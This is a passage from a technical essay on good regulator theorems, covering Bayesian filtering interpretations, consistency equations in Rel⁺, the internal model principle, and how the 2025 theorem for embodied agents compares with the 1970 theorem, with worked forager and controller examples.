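ψ(z | x) g(s | z) = P(s | x) ψ(z | u(x, s)), where P(s | x) = Σ_z′ ψ(z′ | x) g(s | z′).

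Both sides give the joint probability of z and s. The left side draws z from the prior and then generates s. The right side generates s first and then draws z from the member of the family with the updated parameter. (For the coin's bias, an integral replaces the sum.)

A statistician starts with g and looks for a convenient ψ and u. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor start with u, which they take to be the behaviour of a physical machine, and ask whether there are any ψ and g that make the equation true. One of their machines keeps the two counts from the coin example. Another stores only the number k of heads minus tails, and they interpret it as trying to find out whether a coin lands heads with probability 3/4 or 1/4. In state k, its probability for the first hypothesis is

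3^k / (1 + 3^k),

which is 1/2 for k = 0, 3/4 for k = 1 and 9/10 for k = 2. (The formula printed in the paper has a stray factor of 2 and the sign of k reversed.) The machine with two counts can take over this interpretation, because its state determines k. An observer can therefore read the same machine as estimating a bias that could be any number between 0 and 1, or as choosing between two particular coins.

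### The consistency equation

For a hidden state that changes, the model has to describe the change as well as the observation. A *hidden Markov model* is a process κ: Z → Z ⊗ S that takes a hidden state and produces the next hidden state together with a sensor value. Baltieri and colleagues define a *Bayesian filtering interpretation* of a deterministic machine u: X ⊗ S → X as an *interpretation map* ψ: X → Z and a hidden Markov model κ for which these two diagrams are equal:

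```
              ┌───┐
              │   ├── Z
X ──[ ψ ]──Z──┤ κ │
              │   ├── S
              └───┘

=

                               ┌───┐
X ──●──────────────────────────┤   │
    │                          │ u ├──X──[ ψ ]── Z
    │             ┌───┐    ┌───┤   │
    │             │   ├──S─●   └───┘
    └──[ ψ ]──Z───┤ κ │    └──────────────────── S
                  │   ├──Z─●
                  └───┘
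```

This is the *consistency equation*. In the first diagram, ψ turns the machine's state into a belief about the hidden state, and κ produces the next hidden state and a sensor value. Under the interpretation, the output is the machine's prediction of both.

The second diagram starts by copying the machine's state. The lower copy goes through ψ and κ as before, but the dot at the end of the Z wire deletes the next hidden state, leaving only the sensor value. Another dot copies this value. One copy is an output of the diagram, and the other enters u with the upper copy of the machine's state. The output of u is the machine's new state, which ψ turns into a belief. The second diagram therefore takes the hidden state from the machine's updated belief, while the first takes it from the model. The equation requires both diagrams to give the same joint distribution of hidden state and sensor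 value.

In the version by Biehl and Virgo for agents that act, the model has an extra input, κ: Z ⊗ A → Z ⊗ S, which receives an action determined by the machine's state. For finite sets, and with the agent's readout r supplying the action, the equation becomes

Σ_z ψ(z | x) κ(z′, s | z, r(x)) = P(s | x) ψ(z′ | u(x, s)),

where P(s | x) is the sum of the left side over all z′.

The agent in the foraging example has an interpretation of this kind. Let the model have just two hidden states, food on the left and food on the right, and suppose that after each visit the food moves to the other patch with probability 1/10. The observer reads the agent as believing, with probability 9/10, that the food is in the patch it is about to visit. If the agent is in tryL, the two sides of the equation are:

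| Sensor value | Next location | From the model | From the updated belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| hit | left | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |
| hit | right | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| miss | right | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| miss | left | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |

After a miss, the agent switches to tryR, where it believes with probability 9/10 that the food is on the right. Bayes' rule gives the same probability, because the miss proves that the food was on the right, and the food has since had a 1/10 chance of moving. The case of tryR is the same with left and right swapped.

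The equation covers only one step, but Virgo, Biehl and McGregor prove that it extends to any number of steps if the machine is deterministic. The machine's belief after a sequence of inputs is then a correct posterior given its initial belief and the whole sequence. For example, three heads and one tail in any order bring the second coin machine to k = 2, where its probability for the first hypothesis is 9/10. Applying Bayes' rule to the whole sequence gives the same answer, because the first coin is nine times as likely to produce it.

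The 2021 definition also allows a machine to change state at random, in which case every state that could come next with nonzero probability, however small, must carry the correct posterior. This can be very restrictive. Suppose that, whatever its sensor registers, the forager's agent has one chance in a million of ending up in the wrong state. Both tryL and tryR can then follow a hit, so they must represent the same belief. More generally, if every state of a finite machine can follow every other on every input, every consistent interpretation gives all its states the same belief.

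Biehl and Virgo show that some agents also meet their stricter requirement of acting optimally, using a decision problem that Sondik solved in 1978. The hidden state has two possible values, and the agent's state is a number m from 0 to 1, representing its probability for the first value. The agent takes one action when m is below 0.1188 and the other action otherwise. From m = 0.5, for instance, one of the two sensor values moves it to 0.648, the posterior given by Bayes' rule. They also note that the action in an interpretation need not be a real output, so an observer can consistently interpret even a machine with no outputs as influencing the hidden state, although the influence exists only in the interpretation.

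### What the 2025 theorem changes

Virgo and colleagues state the 2025 theorem in terms of sets and functions. The closest Markov category is Rel⁺, whose processes return non-empty sets. Two obstacles prevent a direct translation of the theorem into a filtering interpretation in Rel⁺.

One is that a belief in the theorem may be empty. In four of the forager's fifteen regulating sets, one of its two states has an empty, or absurd, belief. For instance, the regulating set that contains only (tryL, L, 2) pairs tryR with no environment state. We can't fix this by giving tryR an arbitrary non-empty belief, because that belief would have to update consistently too. If the agent in tryR considered every environment state possible, a miss would leave (L, 1) possible, but the agent would move to tryL, where it is certain of (L, 2).

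The other obstacle is that the theorem's condition is an inclusion, whereas the consistency equation in Rel⁺ requires the next belief to equal the exact posterior after every sensor value the agent considers possible. Under R₆, the forager can enter tryL after a hit or a miss, for which the exact posteriors are {(L, 2)} and {(L, 1)} respectively, and one belief can't equal both.

With equality and no empty beliefs, only one of the fifteen readings remains, the fully certain one from R₂. So tryL can't also represent the initial ignorance of an animal with a full reserve and no idea where the food is. An agent that starts with that belief and updates it exactly needs more states:

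| State | Patch visited | Belief | After a hit | After a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | left | {(L, 2), (R, 2)} | stayL | goR |
| stayL | left | {(L, 2)} | stayL | subjectively impossible |
| goR | right | {(R, 1)} | stayR | subjectively impossible |
| stayR | right | {(R, 2)} | stayR | subjectively impossible |

These four beliefs are different, so the agent needs four states. The original agent keeps the animal alive with two, and an observer can interpret it as initially ignorant only by allowing it to forget. A theorem about every good regulator would therefore need a more complicated model for agents like this one if it used the stricter equation.

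### The condition as an inclusion between relations

Virgo and colleagues do not put their condition into categorical form, but it can be translated into the category of all relations, where a process may return the empty set. Such processes break the last of the Markov category laws, so this category is a CD-category, as defined by Cho and Jacobs, but not a Markov category.

Let j: X → Z ⊗ S be the relation

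j = copy_X ; (ψ ⊗ r) ; f.

It takes an agent state x to all the pairs of next model state and sensor value that the agent considers possible. Let q = j ; (del_Z ⊗ id_S), which keeps only the sensor values. The belief map ψ is consistent if and only if

j ⊆ copy_X ; (id_X ⊗ q) ; (id_X ⊗ copy_S) ; (u ⊗ id_S) ; (ψ ⊗ id_S).

The inclusion means that, for each agent state, every pair on the left is also on the right. For an agent state x and a sensor value s, the model states paired with s on the left are those in update(ψ(x), r(x), s). If the agent considers s impossible, neither side has any model states paired with s, so the inclusion holds automatically. Otherwise, those on the right are the members of ψ(u(x, s)), and the inclusion is the condition in the 2025 theorem, update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s)). Replacing ⊆ with = gives the acting version of the consistency equation.

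The condition on the coupled system is much shorter in this language. A regulating set R is a non-empty subset of X × Y, so it is a process from I to X ⊗ Y in Rel⁺, and it is forward-closed when

R ; h ⊆ R.

Here R ; h is the set of states that the system can reach in one step from R. Both R and h belong to Rel⁺, and the empty sets appear only when we divide R into a separate belief for each agent state. Even this condition uses an ordering of processes by inclusion, which the laws of Markov categories do not supply.

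### Environments with several possible next states

The theorem concerns deterministic systems, but Virgo and colleagues note that extending it to possibilistic ones would be straightforward. Suppose e(y, a) is a non-empty set of possible pairs (y′, s) instead of a single pair. A set R is now forward-closed if every possible successor of every state in R is also in R. The update rule becomes

update(B, a, s) = { z′ : (z′, s) is in f(z, a) for some z in B }.

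The proof of the lemma works as before, except that the set { y′ : (y′, s) is in e(y, r(x)) } may now have more than one member. The rest of the theorem does not involve the dynamics.

Suppose, for example, that the forager's food may move to the other patch whenever the animal has just eaten. From (tryL, L, 2), the next state can be (tryL, L, 2) or (tryL, R, 2). R₆ contains both and is still forward-closed, but R₂ contains only the first, so it is no longer a regulating set. Possibilities can now split as well as merge. After a hit on the left, a careful person would consider both (L, 2) and (R, 2) possible, so the agent is correct not to rule out the right-hand patch.

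The possibilistic theorem treats rare events like common ones. If the food may also move after a miss, it can move twice in a row and starve the animal, so deletion removes every state and leaves no regulating set. This holds even if each move has a probability of only 1 in 1,000, although an animal that starts at the correct patch with a full reserve would then last about a million steps on average. Saying that such an animal regulates well would require a theorem with probabilities.

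### Why probabilities are harder

Virgo and colleagues call the extension to stochastic systems "not obvious", without giving reasons. One difficulty is that the inclusion has no useful counterpart for distributions. A larger set is a weaker belief, so anyone who accepts the smaller set must also accept the larger one. But probabilities sum to 1, so if no outcome is more probable under a distribution p than under q, then p and q are equal. Replacing = with ≤ in the consistency equation would therefore change nothing.

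With sets, forgetting can only make an agent more cautious, but averaging probabilities in place of forgetting can also make it overconfident. Suppose again that the food moves with probability 1/10 after each visit, but now the animal overlooks food that is there one time in five. In the long run, the animal is about to visit the correct patch on about 77.6% of steps, so an observer could attribute that degree of confidence to it in both its states. Starting from this belief, after a hit Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.9 that the food is in the next patch, and after a miss about 0.573. The attributed belief is the average of these posteriors, weighted by how often hits and misses occur. It is too cautious after a hit and more confident than the evidence allows after a miss.

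The average in this example comes from a *stationary* distribution, which a step of the coupled system leaves unchanged. Stationarity resembles forward closure, with μ ; h = μ in place of R ; h ⊆ R. Virgo and colleagues point out that some versions of the free energy principle obtain a map similar to ψ from a stationary state, much as they themselves obtain ψ from a forward-closed set. They don't know whether there is a precise relationship. In 2021, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor suggested that approximate Bayesian reasoning should have its own consistency equations, which would be one way to allow for imperfect beliefs.

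If the beliefs have to be exact, an agent may need infinitely many states. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, give an example in which the environment's hidden state is a single bit. The action "reset" replaces the bit with the result of a fair coin flip, and "hold" leaves it alone. After either action, the agent receives a reading of the bit that is wrong with probability η, where 0 < η < 1/2. If the agent starts with even odds and holds n times, and k of the readings are 1, the odds that the bit is 1 are

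r^(2k−n), where r = (1 − η)/η.

For η = 1/4, r is 3, and the calculation is the same as for the machine that stores heads minus tails. A run of ones takes the odds through 3, 9, 27 and so on without end. Each of these beliefs gives a different probability for the next reading, so an exact filter can't merge any of them. A finite-state agent that always holds can have an exact interpretation with this model only if it is certain of the bit from the start.

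Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues then connect the environment to a controller with three states. It resets the bit, holds once, holds again if the reading after the first hold was 1, and then starts over. It therefore never holds more than twice in a row, and the joint behaviour of controller and environment has only five predictive states. Four of them occur before a hold. For η = 1/4, the probability that the bit is 1 is 3/4 or 1/4 before the first hold, and 9/10 or 1/2 before the second. The fifth covers every case in which the controller is about to reset, because the reset makes the old value of the bit irrelevant.

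Under an exact filtering interpretation, an agent has to track even beliefs that no longer matter. Just before a reset, the probability that the bit is 1 can take five values, ranging from 1/10 to 27/28. With the four from the other steps, an agent that behaved like this controller and updated its beliefs about the bit exactly would need nine states, while the controller has three. By contrast, the theorem's condition always allows a possibilistic interpretation of the three-state controller, even if only the uninformative one in which the controller is completely uncertain in every state.

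### Belief updating as determinisation

The rule for updating sets resembles the *powerset construction* in computer science. In a nondeterministic automaton, the current state and input may allow several next states. The powerset construction turns it into a deterministic automaton whose states are sets of the original states. After each input, the new set contains every state that the original automaton could have reached. The rule for updating sets also removes possibilities that conflict with the sensor value. *Bayesian updates from coalgebraic determinisation* (Baltieri and Virgo, 2026) shows that Bayesian filtering is an instance of determinisation, a general form of the powerset construction.

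*A good regulator theorem for embodied agents* builds on *Unifilar Machines and the Adjoint Structure of Bayesian Filtering* (Virgo, 2023). A machine is *unifilar* if its output may be random but its current state, input and output together determine its next state. An ideal Bayesian reasoner forms a unifilar machine whose states are beliefs. The next sensor reading is uncertain, but once it is known, Bayes' rule determines the new belief. Converting a stochastic machine into the corresponding machine of beliefs is called *unifilarisation*. Virgo showed that a more compact filter, such as the Kalman filter, which uses only Gaussian distributions, is correct exactly when there is a suitable map from it into the system it models.

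Baltieri and Virgo prove that unifilarisation and determinisation give the same result for stochastic Mealy machines. For stochastic Moore machines, by contrast, determinisation averages over the possible states without conditioning on outputs. If a hidden bit starts at even odds and never changes, the resulting belief stays at even odds whatever the outputs are. This is enough to predict each output separately, but not whole sequences. For example, determinisation doesn't distinguish a Moore machine that flips a fair coin once and repeats the result forever from one that flips the coin again at every step. A Mealy machine produces its output and next state together, so determinisation preserves the correlation between them, and the Bayesian update comes from this correlation.

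For this to work, every joint belief about an output and a next state must split in exactly one way into a belief about the output and, for each output considered possible, a belief about the next state. A probability distribution splits into a marginal and conditionals. A non-empty finite set of pairs also splits into the set of first members and, for each first member, the non-empty set of second members paired with it. Determinising the forager's environment with such sets as beliefs gives the exact update rule, which the four-state agent above follows from the initial belief {(L, 2), (R, 2)}.

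Baltieri and Virgo note that collections of subsets that include the empty set don't fit, at least in the obvious way. Suppose there is only one output and one state. Then there are two sets of pairs, the empty set and the set containing the only pair. But there are three ways to specify the parts separately. Either the output is considered impossible, or it is considered possible and the set of next states is either empty or full. The first two both give the empty set of pairs, so the split isn't unique. The collection of all non-empty subsets, including infinite ones, satisfies the splitting condition, but it lacks a final coalgebra, a single machine whose states represent all the possible observable behaviours.

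## The related result for the internal model principle

In March 2025, five months before the theorem for embodied agents appeared, Baltieri and colleagues used filtering interpretations to study the internal model principle of control theory. According to this principle, a controller that completely cancels a class of disturbances must contain a model of whatever produces them. They proved that an observer can also interpret such a controller as having beliefs. The principle rests on assumptions that the later theorem avoids.

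### Cancelling disturbances completely

Suppose a room loses heat at a constant rate of 600 watts, and the heater's controller does not store this figure. A simple controller sets the power in proportion to the error, the number of degrees by which the room is too cold. If it supplies 300 watts per degree, the room settles 2 degrees below the target, because a 2-degree error produces 600 watts. At 600 watts per degree the error falls to 1 degree, but no finite setting removes it. An *integrator* raises the power while the room is too cold and lowers it while the room is too warm. The system can settle only when the error is zero and the power is 600 watts.

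When the error is zero, an integrator holds its output at whatever level it has reached, so it can generate any constant signal by itself, and constant disturbances are the ones it can cancel. Sontag's *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* states the general principle that a system that adapts to every signal in some class must contain a subsystem that can generate all of them. Sontag calls this a "mold" for many possible theorems, each with its own technical conditions. Some condition is necessary, because a system whose output is always zero adapts to every signal and need not contain a subsystem that generates any of them.

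In the 1970s, Francis and Wonham proved a version of the principle for linear systems that requires regulation to survive arbitrary changes to the controlled system. Sontag's version instead requires the output to respond to sudden changes in the input, which is easier to check in biology. It applies, for example, to a model of how the bacterium *E. coli* adapts to a constant concentration of a chemical. In this model, the total concentration of receptors acts as the integrator, since its rate of change equals the error.

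Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025), in *Regulation without calibration*, consider integral control the clearest success of this theory. An integrator needs no calibration because it can generate any constant signal. But for disturbances that vary over time, the principle requires an exact internal copy of the external signal, which they think is unrealistic. They suggest regulating only discrete events, such as the moments when a pendulum passes through the vertical, but do not yet have a theory of how to do so.

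### A disturbance with four phases

Baltieri and colleagues work in discrete time and divide the system into three parts. The *environment* produces disturbances, the *plant* is the thing to be regulated, and the *controller* acts on the plant.

For example, let the environment cycle through the phases 0, 1, 2 and 3. It pushes a machine, the plant, to the left in phases 0 and 2 and to the right in phases 1 and 3. The controller has two states, "even" and "odd". It pushes right in the even state and left in the odd state, so the two pushes cancel if the controller's state matches the parity of the phase. If they don't cancel, the machine trips and spends the next step resetting, when pushes have no effect. The controller's only input is whether the machine is running or tripped. It changes state after each step in which the machine is running and keeps its state after each step in which the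 machine is tripped.

If the controller starts out of step, this pause corrects its timing:

| Time | Phase | Disturbance | Machine | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | left | running | odd (pushes left) |
| 1 | 1 | right | tripped | even (pushes right) |
| 2 | 2 | left | running | even (pushes right) |
| 3 | 3 | right | running | odd (pushes left) |

From time 2 onwards, the pushes always cancel. The whole system has sixteen states, and it reaches this pattern from any of them in at most three steps. It then cycles forever through four states, one for each phase.

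### The four assumptions

Assumption 1 is that nothing affects the environment from outside and that the controller's next state depends on its own state and the plant's. The controller thus observes the plant fully. Under this assumption, one can extract the controller's state from the state of the whole system and follow it over time.

Assumption 2 is the strict form of regulation discussed earlier, in which every starting state eventually leads into a forward-closed part of the target set. Baltieri and colleagues call this part the *attracting full system*. In the example, the target set contains the eight states in which the machine is running, and the attracting full system contains the four of these in which the controller is also in step. The remaining assumptions concern only what happens within the attracting full system.

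Under Assumption 3, the settled controller is autonomous, meaning its next state depends only on its current state. The assumption is motivated by error feedback, where the controller receives a correcting signal only when the system is off target. Thobani's further reason is that a genuine model should not depend on fresh information from the outside world at every moment. The controller may still have learned from earlier errors. In the table, the trip at time 1 puts the controller in step, and it needs no more information after that.

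Baltieri and colleagues call this assumption quite strong and note that many control strategies violate it. For instance, if there is noise and the target allows some margin, the controller has to react to the noise while the system is still within the margin. *Seven ways to improve the Internal Model Principle* adds that in many real control systems the error becomes small but never reaches zero. It also objects that an autonomous controller can match its environment only by correlation. A clock in Aberystwyth agrees with a clock in Brighton, but if someone moves the hands of one, the other does not follow. For the same reason, a deterministic, autonomous controller cannot stay matched to an environment that changes at random.

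Autonomy can be derived instead of assumed. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, considers regulation that stays perfect under a wide range of perturbations. If these perturbations can put the environment and plant into any of their states without changing the controller's current or next state, then the controller's next state cannot depend on theirs. But this replaces the strong assumption of autonomy with another strong assumption, that the set of perturbations is very rich.

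Assumption 4 states that, once the system has settled, each state of the environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system. The example satisfies this, because in phase 2, for instance, the machine must be running and the controller must be in its even state. Baltieri and colleagues find the assumption hard to motivate in practice. It fails if we give the controller an indicator light that stays on or off forever, depending on how someone set it. The controller works as well as before, but each phase now occurs with two states of the whole system, one with the light on and one with it off.

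### What the controller models

A system M models a system W in the same sense as the seven-position wheel models the calendar, through a function μ from W's states onto M's that respects the dynamics. If g is the rule for W's next state and g_M is the rule for M's, this means that

μ(g(w)) = g_M(μ(w)) for every state w of W.

Theorem II.13 states that, under Assumptions 1 to 3, the settled controller is a model of the attracting full system. The function μ picks out the controller's part of the whole state. It reaches every settled controller state because a controller state counts as settled only if it occurs in the attracting full system. It respects the dynamics because the controller is part of the system and, by Assumption 3, has a rule g_M of its own. Without Assumption 3, one controller state could have several successors depending on the plant, so there would be no such rule.

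The system that the controller models includes the controller itself. A model of the environment alone requires Assumption 4, under which each environment state determines a unique state of the whole system, and therefore the controller's state. This gives a function from environment states to controller states, so the settled controller is a model of the settled environment (Theorem II.15). In the example, the function sends phases 0 and 2 to "even" and phases 1 and 3 to "odd". With the indicator light, no such function exists, but Theorem II.13 still applies.

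Baltieri and colleagues regard Theorem II.13 as the stronger result because it needs fewer assumptions. Neither theorem requires much proof given its assumptions. A reader of *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanation of Wonham's version, commented that the theorem seemed to assume its conclusion. The author largely agreed, and replied that the interesting claim is that real controllers satisfy the assumptions when they are doing their job. If that is the interesting claim, the doubts about Assumptions 3 and 4 matter more than the proofs.

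Wonham also requires the environment to be *detectable*, which means that the full sequence of controller states must determine where the environment started. Together with autonomy, this makes μ one-to-one. If two settled states of the system shared a controller state, the controller would go through the same sequence from both, so the sequence could not distinguish them. The odd-even controller does not meet this requirement, because it alternates in the same way whether the disturbance starts in phase 0 or phase 2. Wonham notes that one can drop the requirement by replacing the environment with the part of it observable through the controller. In the odd-even example, that part is a disturbance with two phases, and the controller is an exact copy of it.

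### From being a model to having one

Reading μ backwards, as with the wheel, gives the belief map

ψ(m) = { w : μ(w) = m }.

For the odd-even controller and its environment, ψ(even) = {0, 2} and ψ(odd) = {1, 3}. Theorem IV.5 states that beliefs obtained this way always form part of a Bayesian filtering interpretation in Rel⁺, the category whose processes return non-empty sets. Every belief is non-empty because μ reaches every state of M.

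A filtering interpretation also needs a hidden Markov model, which produces the next hidden state and an observation. Baltieri and colleagues take the observation to be the current world state w itself, and let the next state be anything in the set

ḡ(w) = { w′ : μ(w′) = μ(g(w)) }.

This is a blurred version of the true dynamics. It allows the true next state and every other state that μ maps to the same value. In the example, the true dynamics sends phase k to k + 1, while the blurred dynamics sends it to {k + 1, k + 3}, counting modulo 4. So phases 0 and 2 can each lead to 1 or 3, and phases 1 and 3 can each lead to 0 or 2.

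To prove the theorem, take a controller state m and any observation w that is possible under its belief, so that μ(w) = m. According to the blurred dynamics, the next state is one for which

μ(w′) = μ(g(w)) = g_M(μ(w)) = g_M(m).

The set of all such states is ψ(g_M(m)), the belief attached to the controller's next state. The exact posterior therefore equals the next belief, as the consistency equation requires. The posterior does not depend on w, so it is the same for every possible observation. Baltieri and colleagues prove this with string diagrams, using a property of Rel⁺ called *positivity*. If running f and then g gives a deterministic process, positivity lets us compute its result directly from the input, separately from the intermediate value. Here the input is the controller's state, the intermediate value is the world's state, and the result is the controller's next state.

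The blurring is needed because the observation is so informative. With the true dynamics, someone who believed {0, 2} and then observed phase 0 would conclude that the next phase was 1, but the controller's next belief is {1, 3}, so the equation would fail. Under the blurred dynamics, phase 0 may be followed by 1 or 3, and the posterior is {1, 3}. The drawback is that the observer attributes to the controller a model in which the disturbance can jump from phase 0 to phase 3, which never happens. If μ is one-to-one, as Wonham requires, the blurring disappears and the controller is always certain of the world's state.

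Theorem IV.5 applies to both versions of the internal model principle. With Theorem II.13, the beliefs are about the whole system, including the controller, and with Theorem II.15, they are about the environment. Virgo and colleagues summarise the connection by saying that "being a model" implies "having a model", in senses similar to their own.

The controller is autonomous, however, so Baltieri and colleagues have to give it an input, which it discards, to make it fit the definition of an interpretation. Its beliefs change over time, but never in response to an observation. They also never overlap, so the forager's beliefs under R₆, which do overlap, cannot come from a model of this kind. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the control-theoretic definition of a model is too restrictive from a Bayesian point of view.

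### Why the later theorem needs none of the assumptions

The assumptions ensure that there is a function from the world to the controller that respects the dynamics. The August theorem starts from a regulating set R, a relation between agent states and environment states. R may pair a state on either side with many states on the other, so it need not be a function in either direction.

Variants of the four-phase example show how the theorem holds without each assumption. If the controller changes state at every step, even when the machine has tripped, it never recovers from a wrong start, so Assumption 2 fails. But if it starts synchronized with the machine, it stays synchronized, so the same four settled states still form a regulating set, and the controller still has the beliefs {0, 2} and {1, 3} about the phase. Adding the indicator light, which violates Assumption 4, gives the controller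 four states instead of two. It believes {0, 2} in both of its even states, whether the light is on or off.

Suppose Assumption 3 is dropped, and the disturbance pushes left in phases 0 and 1 and right in phases 2 and 3. The machine now has a gauge that shows the direction of the next push. The controller sets its next state to "left" or "right" to match, and then pushes the other way. If it starts in the correct state, it cancels every push. But it is not autonomous, because its "left" state is followed by "left" in phase 0 and by "right" in phase 1. The internal model principle therefore does not apply, and the controller is not a model of the disturbance, because there is no rule g_M.

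It nevertheless has one in the sense of the August theorem:

| Controller state | Belief about the phase | Gauge reading | Exact posterior | Next belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | {0, 1} | left | {1} | {0, 1} |
| left | {0, 1} | right | {2} | {2, 3} |
| right | {2, 3} | right | {3} | {2, 3} |
| right | {2, 3} | left | {0} | {0, 1} |

Each posterior lies within the next belief, as consistency requires. Here the gauge reading affects the beliefs, although the controller discards part of what the reading implies. Because it discards this information, the blurred dynamics are unnecessary. The theorem keeps the true dynamics and allows the belief to be larger than the exact posterior, whereas Theorem IV.5 loosens the dynamics so that the two can be equal.

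As for Assumption 1, the August theorem combines environment and plant into a single machine Y, which the agent may affect in any way but observes only through its sensors. Virgo and colleagues mention the requirement that the plant be fully observed as a particular obstacle to applying the March result to embodied agents. The forager would be an example, since its plant would most naturally be its energy reserve, which its sensor does not register. The lemma allows partial observation because the update rule keeps every environment state that is compatible with the sensor value.

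Virgo and colleagues call their August theorem simpler and stronger than the March result. It covers many more agents, but where the internal model principle applies, the principle establishes something that the August theorem does not. Once in step, the odd-even controller can keep cancelling the disturbance through its own dynamics, even if its input from the machine is stuck at "running". The other controller has a model according to the August theorem, but it soon fails if the gauge sticks, because it cannot reproduce the disturbance without continual information from outside.

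## What the theorem assumes and what it drops from 1970

Virgo and colleagues write that their theorem needs no assumptions beyond "a fairly minimal definition of regulation". The 1970 theorem covers only regulators that are both optimal and as simple as possible. The two theorems also use different definitions of regulation and of a model, and the 2025 definitions introduce some assumptions.

### The two theorems compared

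| | 1970 theorem | 2025 theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | One response to one system state | An endless loop of actions and sensor values |
| Access to the system | Complete, in the proof | Only through the sensors |
| Chance | Random system states, possibly random responses | None |
| Success | Lowest possible outcome entropy | Never leaving the good set, from at least one start |
| Simplicity condition | No unnecessary randomness | None |
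| Regulators covered | The simplest optimal ones | All good regulators |
| Direction of the map | From system states to responses | From agent states to sets of environment states |
| "Model" | The function from states to responses | An environment about which the agent's attributed beliefs update consistently |
| Converse | None | Suitable beliefs guarantee success |

The 1970 set-up has no time steps. Conant and Ashby thought their general account of regulation covered regulators with memory, because its variables can depend on earlier events. They also let the probabilities of the system's states drift slowly, and the best map from states to responses then drifts with them. But an outcome never affects the system's next state, so a response has no later consequences. In the 2025 set-up, outcomes do affect the next state. When the forager guesses wrong, it loses a unit of reserve, which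 may leave it with too little for another mistake.

The 2025 theorem partly returns to a criterion for success that Conant and Ashby set aside in favour of entropy. Their first definition, taken from Sommerhoff's 1950 work, calls a regulator good if the outcome falls in a set G of good outcomes for every disturbance that can occur. The 2025 definition also uses a good set, but requires success from at least one starting point rather than against every disturbance.

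A regulator can achieve low entropy by reliably producing a bad outcome, as with the thermostat that always reaches 350 °F. A commenter on Wentworth's *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* imagines a city whose streets tend to fill with garbage, where doing nothing gives lower entropy than an effort that works only some of the time. A reply suggests attaching coin flips to the outcome, with more flips for worse outcomes. If garbage brings ten flips and clean streets bring none, doing nothing gives 10 bits of entropy, while an effort that works half the time gives 6. This corrects the ranking, but someone has to decide which outcomes get more flips, so the goal still comes from outside, as it does with a good set. The flips also make the outcome random, and the reply concedes that the 1970 proof does not work for this construction.

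The word "model" also changes meaning. The abstract of the 1970 paper says the regulator must be "isomorphic with the system being regulated", but the theorem gives only a function from system states to responses, which may send many states to one response. The 2025 map starts from the agent's internal states, which do not appear in the 1970 theorem, so it can distinguish internal states that lead to the same action. For example, the four-state forager that updates its beliefs exactly visits the left patch in both "start" and "stayL", but it is unsure where the food is in "start" and certain in "stayL". A map from system states to responses cannot represent this difference.

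### What the new theorem gives up

The 1970 theorem ranks regulators by entropy. The five in the heating example range from 0 to 1.585 bits. In the 2025 theorem, an agent either has a regulating set or does not, so the forager that always goes left is as good a regulator as the one that switches after a miss.

The 1970 theorem also narrows a designer's search. With three kinds of weather and three responses, a designer could randomise the response in infinitely many ways, but there are only 27 functions from weather to response, and at least one is optimal. The 2025 theorem doesn't rule out any designs, because it applies to every agent that succeeds, however it works.

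*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* stresses that the 1970 theorem implies nothing about the regulator's internal structure. The 2025 theorem therefore drops no claim about that structure. It does refer to internal states, but does not restrict them.

### Whether to build a model first

Conant and Ashby imagined a designer wondering how to begin and answered, "A model will be needed; let's build one." Virgo and colleagues don't think their own theorem supports this advice. It assigns a model to every successful agent, even to a doorstop, whose model is trivial. The fact that an observer can describe a finished device this way doesn't show that its designer had to start from a model.

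Engineering practice gives some support to this view. In the discussion under *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, one commenter describes a precision temperature controller that senses nothing but the temperature it controls. It uses a PID rule, which sets the heating from the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change, and its manual gives no sign of a model. (By the internal model principle, accumulating the error amounts to containing a model of constant disturbances, but an engineer can install this feature without first modelling the room.)

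Another commenter proposes controlling a house's heating using only measurements of the outdoor temperature and sunlight. The reply is that the controller would then have to account for the conductivity of the walls, the power of the heater, the temperature of adjoining rooms and the warmth given off by people and pets. The designer would need an indoor thermometer anyway to calibrate all this. Similarly, a robot that works out its position by counting the turns of its wheels has to assume something about how well they grip.

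In these examples, an explicit model is necessary when the device can't sense the quantity it must control. A model may be worthwhile in other cases too, since PID controllers are not optimal in general and perform poorly in some applications. But whether to build one depends on the task and the available sensors, and can't be determined from either theorem.

### Assumptions inside the definitions

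The 2025 theorem avoids the 1970 simplicity condition and the four assumptions of the internal model principle. It assumes nothing beyond its definitions, but those definitions exclude many systems.

The theorem requires time to pass in discrete steps. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the general concept of a machine extends to continuous time, although their results are somewhat specialised. Commenters on *A Straightforward Explanation* disagree about how much the restriction matters for a thermostat. One objects that time is continuous outside digital electronics, and that the causal relations in a more complicated system may depend on the chosen time step. Another replies that sampling often enough preserves all the information in the sensor's signal. Steps that are too long can hide failures of regulation. Suppose an animal's temperature falls dangerously low every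 night and recovers by noon. In a model with one step per day, taken at noon, its temperature never leaves the good set.

The definitions also take the boundary between agent and environment as given. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects to treating both sides as Moore machines, because nothing in the formulation then distinguishes the agent from its environment. It counts the 2025 theorem among its examples, although the environment there is a Mealy machine. Virgo and colleagues do remark that their definition of regulation is symmetric apart from this difference. With small changes, an observer could attribute beliefs to the environment instead. Under R₆, when the food is on the left and the reserve is 1, the agent must be in tryL, so the observer would describe the environment as certain of the agent's state. When the reserve is full, the observer would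 describe it as unsure.

The boundary also cannot change during a run, because the sets of states, actions and sensor values are fixed. Organisms, however, build and repair their own boundaries. In the theory of autopoiesis, which defines living things by their continual self-production, an organism maintains its own organisation. Virgo and colleagues mention this in a footnote but treat its mathematical description as beyond the scope of their paper.

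The theorem also assumes that the observer knows the environment's evolution function e, though the agent need not. The observer needs e to check whether a set is forward-closed.

### A forager that sometimes fails

The remaining assumptions are that the system is deterministic and that success is perfect and permanent. A good regulator needs to succeed from only one starting state, but from there it must keep succeeding at every later step.

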